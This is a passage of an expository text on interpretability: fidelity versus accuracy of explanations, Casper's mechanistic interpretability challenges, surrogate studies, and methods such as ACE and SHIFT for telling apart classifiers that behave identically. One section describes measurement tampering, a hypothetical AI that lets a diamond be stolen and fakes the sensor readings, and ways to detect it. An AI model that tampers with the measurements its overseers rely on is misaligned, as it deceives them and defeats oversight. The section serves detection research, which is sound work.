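Whether those corrections are welcome depends on what the tree is for. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that when a network is wrong about a case, a description can match the network or the truth but not both, and called this the *fidelity–accuracy dilemma*. Someone who wants a readable replacement for the network should maximise accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should maximise fidelity and ignore accuracy. Zhou considers a description that is more accurate than the network undesirable for understanding it, because such a description can't show how the network works.

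The triangle bounds imply that a classifier that is 50% accurate and a description of it that is 70% accurate must differ on at least 20% of cases. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, renewed the argument, applying it to modern explanation methods, and added that an overly accurate description can hide the original model's limitations. A shop manager who read such a description would expect the classifier to catch short complaints that it misses.

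### Recovering a secret rule from an image network

In 2023 Stephen Casper set two puzzles in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out how a trained network uses its internal numbers to compute its answers. For each puzzle he wrote a secret labelling function, trained a small network on its labels and published the network. Contestants had to explain the network and recover the function. Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second "with some reservations".

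The network in the first puzzle sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The secret rule compared each image with one particular picture of a 1 by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness. Images with a small or large total were class 1, and those with a medium total were class 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that some of the network's neurons responded to images like this 1 and others to images like its negative, and that strong activity in either group produced the answer "class 1". They then wrote their own rule, which subtracts a constant grey from the picture of the 1, multiplies each pixel's brightness in the input image by that of the matching pixel in the adjusted picture, and adds up the results. The rule assigns images with a medium total to class 0.

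This rule is nearly the same as Casper's, though it looks different. The two can differ only if the picture has grey pixels. If every pixel is pure black or pure white, the total in one rule is a fixed number minus twice the total in the other, so a medium total in one is a medium total in the other.

Their rule matched the network on 96.2% of images, and the network was 95.6% accurate on its test set. A description identical to the true rule must have a fidelity equal to the network's accuracy on the same images, so these two figures are encouraging. But they couldn't settle the matter, because the rule could still have been wrong on up to 8.2% of images. Casper confirmed the answer. He regretted publishing the picture as a hint, because it let one person find the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network.

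### A transformer that didn't learn its rule

The network in the second puzzle was a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Its input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and its answer was 0 or 1. Casper later published the labelling function, which works like this:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3 to z.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2 from z.
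4. Calculate x^1.5 and drop the decimals. Divide by 8, take the remainder, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
5. If x + y < 133 and z < −3, add 5.5 to z.
6. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 30 and y = 20, step 2 adds nothing, because 900 is more than 894. Step 3 subtracts 2. In step 4, 30^1.5 is about 164.3, 164 leaves a remainder of 4, and z falls by 1 to −3. Step 5 doesn't apply, so the label is 0. If y is 21 instead, step 2 adds 3, so z ends at 0 and the label is 1.

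Casper trained the transformer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. It was 98.6% accurate over all the pairs. Its mistakes were near the curved boundaries that steps 2 and 3 create. It did very well on the irregular stripes from step 4, which depend only on x.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first simplified the network by fixing its *attention* at its average. Attention sets how much information each position in a transformer takes from the earlier ones, and it normally varies with the input. The simplified version matched the full network on 92.9% of pairs and the true labels on 92.7%.

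Here the description h is the simplified version, which disagrees with the full network on 7.1% of pairs. The full network's error is 1.4%. The simplified version's accuracy is 92.7%, within the bounds of 91.5% and 94.3%. By the exact equation, m is about 0.6%, so holding the attention fixed corrected a little under half of the network's mistakes but created errors on about 6.5% of pairs.

The solvers then reduced the simplified version to a short recipe. It looks up one number for x and one for y in a pair of lists and adds them, then does the same with a second pair of lists. It answers 1 if both sums are above their thresholds and 0 otherwise. The recipe matched the simplified version on 97.9% of pairs and the full network on 91.5%. In their write-up, the solvers conclude that the four lists fit at least 91.5% of "the data", but 91.5% is the recipe's agreement with the network. Its agreement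 with the true labels could be anywhere from 90.1% to 92.9%.

Nothing in the lists resembles square roots or remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the rest by interpolation, labelling new pairs like their neighbours. They thought it had never learned the labelling function, so nobody could recover that function from its weights.

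### An ablation score with two references

The researchers tested their explanation by replacing parts of the network's internal state with the corresponding parts from other inputs. They chose inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, so the network's answers should stay the same if the explanation is correct. With all these replacements made at once, the score for the full network was 94.1%.

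The write-up's summary defines this score as agreement with the unaltered network, but its results list it as agreement with the true labels, with an expected maximum of 98.6%. One listed score is 99.3%. If that is agreement with the true labels, randomising all but three of the internal state's 128 dimensions made the network more accurate, which is possible but unlikely. If it is agreement with the unaltered network, the maximum is 100% and a score of 99.3% is unsurprising.

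Confusing the two quantities matters little here, because whichever one the 94.1% measures, the triangle bounds put the other between 92.7% and 95.5%. If the network's accuracy were 70%, the other quantity could be anywhere between about 64% and 76%.

### Whether missing the function was a failure

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't think so. They had wanted to know what the network was doing and had found out most of it, and they didn't expect that knowing the original function would help them predict the network's behaviour better.

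That last expectation is wrong if we go by fidelity. The labelling function matches the network on 98.6% of pairs, while the recipe matches it on only 91.5%, so the function is the better predictor of the network's answers. But it mispredicts the network on every pair the network gets wrong, and it gives no information about how the network computes its answers.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He thought it thorough enough to deserve the prize, but it hadn't recovered the function, as his challenge required. He took the result as evidence against the idea that networks contain neat programs. It also made him less hopeful about *microscope AI*, the plan to learn about the world by studying what a model has learned, because someone could understand this transformer very well and still not know the rule behind its labels.

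His worry is justified for this network. The recipe gets over 90% of the labels right, but only for the numbers in its lists, so it can't label x = 200 as the function does. Casper goes further and expects limited progress on thorough explanations of realistic networks. One small transformer trained on an arbitrary function is weak evidence for that, and his own image network is a counterexample, though he also cites theoretical work and the field's general difficulties.

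### A second explanation of the same transformer

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes the claim that the transformer has no coherent algorithm. For each x, the correct label changes at most twice as y goes from 0 to 112, so the labels follow one of six patterns, such as "all 1" or "0, then 1". According to this analysis, the network learns the pattern for each x and roughly where the label changes.

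The evidence includes four neurons, chosen from 1,024, whose combined output matches the full network on 98.7% of pairs. Attention also matters, although Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to find only noise there. The network has eight attention heads, each of which does its own weighting. When the author fixed six heads and left two alone, agreement with the full network was 98.9%, compared with 92.9% when the author fixed all eight.

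The 98.7% isn't directly comparable with the recipe's 91.5%, because the four neurons still depend on everything before them in the network, including the attention, while the recipe is self-contained. The author is also unsure that the explanation is right and notes that, if the earlier explanation was wrong, the replacement test failed to show it.

The triangle bounds imply that the recipe and the four neurons give the same answer on at least 90.2% of pairs. Casper commented that the two projects nevertheless described the same process fairly differently. Descriptions with high fidelity must agree on most answers, but they can still disagree about how the network arrives at them. The author later suggested that the two accounts may be compatible, because the network could use a rule for each row and interpolate to find where the label changes.

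### A faithful copy that predicts poorly

A *surrogate* is a simple model trained to copy a complicated one, usually so that people can study the copy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested whether a surrogate that copies a model well also captures what makes that model accurate. The models predicted numbers, such as medical costs, and the scores are R², the share of the variation that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

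For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a neural network on the data, a linear surrogate on the network's predictions, and an ordinary linear model on the data. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. These are the scores against the real costs:

| Model | R² against real costs |
| --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
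| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate copied the network well but predicted costs worse than a model of the same form trained without the network. Craven and Shavlik's trees, by contrast, beat the trees trained directly on the data. One likely reason is that Trepan could query the network on as many made-up inputs as it needed, while C4.5 had only the training examples.

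Eshbaugh's gap is suspiciously large, though. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, the difference between them (0.11) would have to come from a linear pattern in the network's errors, which total only 0.13. A trained network would rarely miss such a simple pattern while capturing almost everything else, so part of the gap may come from small samples or from how the surrogate was fitted.

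An experiment with California house prices supports the main point better. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the lowest and highest 10%.

| Test data | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest incomes | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
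| Highest incomes | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for middle and high incomes, but the network was more accurate for middle incomes and the surrogate was more accurate for high incomes. The errors here are root-mean-square errors, which also obey the triangle bounds. As the network's error grows, the surrogate's fidelity becomes less informative about the surrogate's error.

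### The same answers for different reasons

Researchers often study a language model that anyone can download and hope their findings apply to commercial models whose internals are secret. The open model serves as a description of the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to test how far such findings carry over.

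The researchers recorded each model's log-odds on BoolQ's yes/no questions, each about a short passage. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and *attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between the changes. Over all pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity was only 0.168. Two models can therefore give similar answers while depending on different parts of the text.

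Much of the agreement in predictions comes from both models being right. If two models are each 90% accurate, the triangle bounds guarantee that they agree on at least 80% of yes/no questions, however differently they work. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose true answer was yes, prediction fidelity fell to 0.498, close to the attribution fidelity of 0.428. For questions whose true answer was no, the two figures were 0.407 and 0.429.

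On questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was the higher of the two measures, at more than 0.5 compared with about 0.2. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting those questions removes much of the variation in the log-odds, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

Models with similar internals didn't necessarily answer for similar reasons either. The open models' attention patterns were almost the same, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but those patterns had practically no relation to which sentences changed the models' answers.

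An open model was still useful on some questions. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, Qwen guessed correctly 82% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing at random and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help identify which guesses to trust.

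If the shop wants to claim that its classifier relies on length, it should therefore test whether the description also predicts *changes* in the classifier's answers. The developers can reuse their shortened complaints and lengthened thank-you notes and count how often the answer changes when the description predicts that it will.

### Fidelity depends on the cases

Fidelity, like accuracy, is an average over a particular set of cases. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows how much the choice of cases matters for *local* surrogates, which describe a model's behaviour around a single input. He trained a neural network on points in a plane, picked 50 points on the network's boundary between two classes, and fitted a simple surrogate to its outputs at random points around each one.

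The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over all test points, but 0.109 near the place the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average. The shop would have the same problem if it measured fidelity on a set with 4% conflict cases.

Burger also compares each surrogate with a simple reference, r:

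skill = 1 − D(h, f)/D(r, f)

Here D is the mean squared difference, and r always predicts the network's average probability. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no improvement on r. The average skill was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the place in question.

The shop can apply the same formula to its disagreement rates. Its classifier called 210 of the 400 messages complaints, so the description "it always answers 'complaint'" disagrees with it on 47.5%. The length description disagrees on 14.5%, which gives a skill of 1 − 14.5/47.5 = 0.69. On the conflict cases, the rates are 46% and 26%, so the skill is 1 − 26/46 = 0.43. This check matters most for a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer, because even a description that only names that answer will have high fidelity.

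The test cases should also be realistic. In another of Burger's experiments, two common methods were used to generate cases from census records, and about 73% of the generated cases contained impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. A surrogate fitted to such cases may describe how the model treats records that can't exist.

Even on realistic cases, different descriptions may have similar fidelity. When Burger shuffled values among the sampled records before fitting the surrogates, their fidelity barely changed, but the top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of explanations. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8%.

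Bewley describes decision trees trained to copy a program that drives a simulated car. The trees chose the same action as the program on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but when they drove the car themselves, they crashed about twice as often as smaller trees that copied the program less closely. One small deviation can put the car in a position that the program would never have reached, and the test cases didn't include such positions.

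### What to report

The shop should report all three comparisons, each on the whole test set and on the conflict cases alone. Suppose the developers try a second description: "It answers 'complaint' when the message is long or contains the word 'refund'." Of the 100 short complaints, 28 contain the word, and the classifier labels 25 of those 28 as complaints. None of the short messages that aren't complaints contain it.

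| Comparison | All 400 messages | 200 conflict cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier against the intended rule (accuracy) | 61.5% | 26% |
| "Long" against the classifier (fidelity) | 85.5% | 74% |
| "Long" against the intended rule | 50% | 0% |
| "Long or 'refund'" against the classifier (fidelity) | 91% | 85% |
| "Long or 'refund'" against the intended rule | 57% | 14% |

The second description is better because its fidelity is higher, both overall and on the conflict cases. Its higher accuracy isn't a reason to prefer it. The developers probably thought of "refund" after reading the classifier's answers to these messages, so they should measure the description's fidelity again on new ones.

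Each percentage needs its reference written next to it, as the mix-up over the transformer's ablation scores shows. The triangle bounds then provide a quick check. If the three disagreement rates in any column violate these bounds, somebody has made an arithmetic error, used different cases for different rows, or confused the classifier's answers with the true labels.

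## Judging a classifier without labelled conflict cases

Most of the tests so far need correctly labelled conflict cases, which the shop might not have. It might have thousands of emails that include some short complaints, but nobody who can label them reliably. Or it might have only messages from the web form and the chat window, which contain no conflict cases.

*Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024) treats both situations as versions of one problem. Two classifiers are *behaviourally identical* on a set of inputs if they give the same answer to every input in the set. The problem is to tell which of two classifiers follows the intended rule and which follows a rival, using their internal activations and inputs on which they are behaviourally identical. Developers also have unlabelled conflict cases in the *relaxed* version, but no conflict cases in the *hard*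 version. Both versions let them use general text, such as a language model's pretraining data.

In the relaxed version, the developers can see where the two classifiers differ but not which one is right. In the hard version, they can't use the outputs to tell the classifiers apart.

The shop could avoid the hard version by writing some short complaints itself. Marks is more concerned with tasks where people can't judge the conflict cases. For example, one classifier might detect true statements and another might detect statements that smart people believe. The two would agree on every statement people can check.

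### Training two heads to disagree

If the shop has unlabelled conflict cases, it can train several classifiers that all fit the training labels but differ on new messages, then use a few reliable labels to choose between them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, ACE. It usually trains one shared network with two *heads*, separate final layers that each give an answer.

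Let A(x) and B(x) be the probabilities that the two heads give to the answer "complaint" for message x. The loss is

loss = L_train + λ·(L_AB + L_BA)

where λ sets the weight of the last two terms:

- L_train is the ordinary loss on the labelled training messages, added up over both heads.
- L_AB makes head A answer "complaint" and head B answer "other" on some unlabelled messages. ACE ranks the unlabelled messages by A(x)·(1 − B(x)), takes the top k, and averages −ln A(x) − ln(1 − B(x)) over them.
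- L_BA is the same with A and B swapped.

Suppose head A gives an email a 70% probability of being a complaint and head B gives it 40%, so head B's probability that it is not a complaint is 60%. The email's ranking score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If that puts it in the top k, it contributes −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.87 to the average. Training might move the two complaint probabilities to 95% and 5%, which would cut the contribution to 0.10. An email that both heads put at 98% has a ranking score of only 0.02, so it probably won't reach the top k, in which case the loss won't train the heads to disagree on it.

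The heads start with small random differences. ACE enlarges these differences where they are already greatest and leaves the other messages alone.

### How many conflict cases to assume

The developers set k by assuming a minimum mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled emails and an assumed minimum of 10%, split evenly between the two kinds of conflict case, k is 50. If one kind may be much rarer than the other, a second version of the loss pools the two rankings and takes the top 100.

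Ideally, one head learns the intended rule and the other learns the rival. In the version with separate rankings, these heads can reach zero loss only if the emails contain at least k conflict cases of each kind. If there were only 20 short complaints, the top 50 would have to include 30 emails on which the ideal heads don't disagree in that way, and those 30 would add to the loss.

Two earlier methods make stronger assumptions. DivDis (Lee, Yao and Finn, *Diversify and Disambiguate*) penalises any statistical dependence between the heads' answers, and D-BAT penalises agreement on every unlabelled case.

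| Method | When the ideal pair avoids any penalty |
| --- | --- |
| ACE | The mix rate is at least as high as assumed, for each kind of conflict case |
| DivDis | The two rules are statistically independent on the unlabelled data |
| D-BAT | Every unlabelled case is a conflict case |

If being a complaint and being long are independent, the mix rate is 50% when half the shop's emails are complaints and half are long. When 10% are complaints and 30% are long, it is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%.

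Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. They averaged each method's accuracy on the intended and rival rules, because a successful method should learn both. The results mostly followed the theory. ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. DivDis was at its best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%.

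Developers who don't know the mix rate can try several assumed minimums for it and watch the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the assumed minimum passes the true mix rate, and then rise. This signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on realistic ones. But the researchers used the true mix rates and test results to choose their cut-off for a "substantial" rise, so the cut-off may not work as well on new data.

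They also tried the standard Waterbirds data, which include a few labelled conflict cases:

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

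ACE's best version learned the background rule far better than DivDis. Its lead in worst-group accuracy is much less certain, because DivDis's score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across training runs. The choice of minimum changed ACE's worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

### Choosing between the heads

In these experiments, the researchers used correct test labels to decide which head had learned which rule. The shop would have to label a few cases itself to decide this. If the better head is right on 80% of the cases where the heads disagree, the shop can label 11 of those cases, chosen at random, and pick the head that is right on most of them. It will pick the better head about 99% of the time.

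A manager therefore doesn't have to label thousands of emails. But if the manager can judge only the clearest conflict cases, then to choose a head, the manager has to assume that the one that does better on those cases is also better on the difficult ones.

The heads may also have learned to disagree about something irrelevant. One might label emails with attachments as complaints and the other might not, while both still use length on messages like those in training. ACE's loss doesn't rule this out. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of the method's two basic limitations, the other being its sensitivity to the assumed mix rate. If both heads are wrong about half the time on the labelled disagreements, the developers should suspect that neither has learned the intended rule.

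### Measurement tampering

Sometimes the task shows which head to use. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond while several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. The system could let a thief take it and then tamper with the sensors. *Measurement tampering detection* means distinguishing cases where the diamond is safe from cases where the sensors only make it look safe.

The developers have *trusted* data, in which the sensors are always right, and *untrusted* data, in which the system may have tampered with them. On the trusted data, "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report that it is there" always give the same answer. On the untrusted data, they differ only when the sensors report a diamond that is gone, because the system never tampers when the diamond is safe. If one classifier head has learned each rule, the intended head must be the one that answers "no" when they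 disagree, so the developers can choose it without labels.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on this task and on a similar one with generated stories. About 10% of the positive readings in the untrusted data were fake. On the diamond task, ACE's AUC was within 0.01 of the best method's 0.985. On the stories, ACE clearly beat DivDis and two simple baselines, but the best method again scored higher, with an AUC of 0.961.

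The best method looks for failed tampering. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the sensors contradict each other. ACE doesn't use such contradictions, so it might have an advantage when a system tampers too skillfully to leave any, but the experiment didn't test this. The best method had scored only 0.95 and 0.86 in the study that introduced the benchmark. Daniels and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

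### Removing features from a classifier

ACE needs unlabelled conflict cases, so it can't help with the hard version. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) solved a simple example of the hard version with a method called SHIFT. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. It was meant to tell professors from nurses based on short professional biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.

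To check the results, they also had a balanced test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier's answers matched the profession in 61.9% of these biographies and the gender in 87.4%. Half the biographies are conflict cases, so the formulas for two rules give

(a + q)/2 = 61.9% and (a + 1 − q)/2 = 87.4%

Adding these gives a = 99.3%, which means q = 24.5%. The classifier was right about the profession in about 99% of agreeing cases and 25% of conflict cases, so it mostly followed gender.

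SHIFT doesn't use the balanced set. It has four steps:

1. Split the language model's activations into *features*. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained for this purpose, approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as female names.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy on the training data depends on each feature, by estimating the effect of setting the feature to zero. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.
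3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words that it makes more likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Most of these had to do with gender.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The developers can then retrain the classifier's final layer on the original training data.

The middle columns below come from the same calculation as before:

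| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Agreeing cases | Conflict cases | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

After retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers also used the balanced data to select the 55 features that contributed most to accuracy on gender. Removing those features gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession but only 62.9% in the worst group, so the human judgements worked at least as well as a selection based on labelled conflict cases.

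When two classifiers behave identically, Marks proposes choosing the one with fewer suspicious features. This count can mislead because, in the two-signal model described earlier, a classifier could give weight to a shortcut without ever following it. The 55 gender features were a good reason for suspicion, but only the balanced set showed that the classifier usually followed gender when it conflicted with the intended signal.

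### Did SHIFT use conflict cases after all?

The autoencoders were trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the texts used to interpret the features also came from it. A commenter on Marks's post argued that the Pile must contain passages about female professors and male nurses. If people needed those passages to understand the features, the experiment was closer to the relaxed version than the hard one.

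Marks replied that the training biographies would probably have been enough. Some features were active only on female pronouns, and a person could notice this from biographies of female nurses. Those biographies couldn't rule out that a feature responds to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, but Marks found that hypothesis strange. He conceded that similar doubts could be more serious with larger models and subtler behaviour.

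Marks's reply is plausible for pronouns, because a feature for nursing should also respond to words like "hospital" and "patients". Repeating the third step with only the training biographies would test his reply directly.

### "True" and "what smart people believe"

Marks expects SHIFT's third step to "completely fail" on the two classifiers that judge statements. One may use a feature for "true" and the other a feature for "true according to smart humans". People interpret a feature by looking at what activates it, and both features would be active on the same checkable statements. Telling the features apart could then be as hard as telling the classifiers apart. (Researchers can study this problem with quirky models.)

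Another commenter pointed out that some features would still be suspicious. For example, a classifier that detects truth shouldn't need a feature for how smart the questioner is, except perhaps to phrase its answer.

Marks suggests interpreting each feature by its role in the network's computation as well as by the inputs that activate it. He also suggests working on problems where suspicious features are easier to recognise. He thinks measurement tampering is a good candidate, because a classifier that predicts the sensor readings must use information about the cameras even when the intended classifier wouldn't.

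### SHIFT on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography experiment with two larger models. These are the accuracies on profession:

| Model | Original | Features removed | Removed, then retrained | Sparse probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 72.8% | 94.2% | 90.5% |
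| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

Removing features helped the larger models much less until the researchers retrained the final layer. If the gender scores in this study also come from the classifier's answers, removing features raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on conflict cases from about 40% to 71% but lowered it on agreeing cases from 99% to 74%. The removed features must also have contributed to the profession answers. Developers could detect this damage with an ordinary held-out test, since it affects agreeing cases.

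The sparse probe is a simpler method that uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. It was 9 points behind SHIFT with retraining on the smallest model but 1 point behind on the largest.

Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, uses sparse regression, which predicts the label from as few features as possible, to choose the features for people to inspect. With retraining, it was about as accurate as SHIFT on all three models. On the largest model, the computation took 107 seconds without retraining, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting features.

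### Testing for the intended mechanism

Besides using SHIFT to look for signs of a rival rule, developers can look for signs that a model uses the intended one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) does this for models that turn English requests into database queries. For example, if a user asks for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", and the database description lists a table called "backup" with a column called "website", the correct query is "SELECT website FROM backup". The intended rule is to look up the table and column names in the description.

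The researchers trained one small model with the descriptions and another without them, so the second could only learn which names usually go with which words. On unseen requests, the second model got 93.5% of the table and column names right without descriptions, while the first got 99.1% right with them.

They then made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the description. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

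- Changing the word changes the log-odds between the right and wrong names by at least 0.4.
- Running the altered prompt with the original activations restored at that word, in a single layer, undoes at least 90% of the change.
- The layer that works most often across all the pairs also works for this one.

The model trained with descriptions passed on 76% of the pairs and the other model on 59%. The 17-point difference is probably not luck, but the second model had never learned to use descriptions, so a pass rate of 59% would be poor evidence that an unknown model follows the intended rule. The second model may have passed this often partly because the paper's first condition counts a change in either direction. The paper also gives two different figures for the average difference in sensitivity between the models, 1.23 and 0.93.

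Habibi and colleagues argue that their test separates the models better than accuracy does, since the models' accuracy on names differed by only about 5 points. But one model got 94.0% of queries entirely correct and the other got 72.1%, a larger gap than their test showed. Conflict cases are also easy to make for this task, because the developers can rename a column in the description and check whether the new name appears in the query.

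### Predicting behaviour from internals

A more ambitious aim is to use a classifier's behaviour and activations on ordinary data to predict what it will do on conflict cases. This is still difficult. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists generalisation among the field's open challenges.

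In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had some success with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. The *counting* rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. The *nesting* rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

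All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. On conflict cases, most of them clearly followed either counting or nesting, but a few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ordinary data, because it gets half the negative examples there wrong. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on ordinary data.

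The researchers then looked at each model's attention on ordinary data. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on conflict cases.

But disabling these heads showed that some of them worked against the nesting rule, so they were a sign of the rule but not its cause. The effect that disabling a head had on ordinary data was also only weakly related to its effect on conflict cases. This is a concern for SHIFT, which chooses features by their estimated effects on ordinary data.

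Such signs have to be checked against conflict cases at some stage. Li and colleagues could confirm that the attention pattern was informative only because they had tested all 270 models on strings where the rules disagree. The shop would have to find a similar sign in classifiers for which it has conflict cases, and hope that the sign means the same thing in this one.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare how a classifier works on data from different sources. For each source and category, they extract a *circuit*, the part of the network that does most of the work for that category. They then calculate

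score = (average similarity of circuits for the same category) − (average similarity of circuits for different categories)

where each comparison is between two sources. If circuits for the same category have an average similarity of 0.85 and circuits for different categories 0.25, the score is 0.60. A high score means that the classifier handles a category in much the same way wherever the data come from.

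The researchers tested the score on 48 image classifiers, each trained on three of four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The ranking by score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the style left out of training. Ordinary validation accuracy on the training styles already had a correlation of 0.73. When they calculated the score from only one style, the correlation fell to between about 0.4 and 0.5. The evidence for the claim that a better score goes with better accuracy on new sources consists of these experiments and a proof for the limiting case of perfect accuracy.

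The score ranks classifiers but doesn't show which rule each one follows. Testing a classifier on a new style is also different from testing it on cases where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The shop couldn't calculate the score anyway, because each of its categories comes from a single source.
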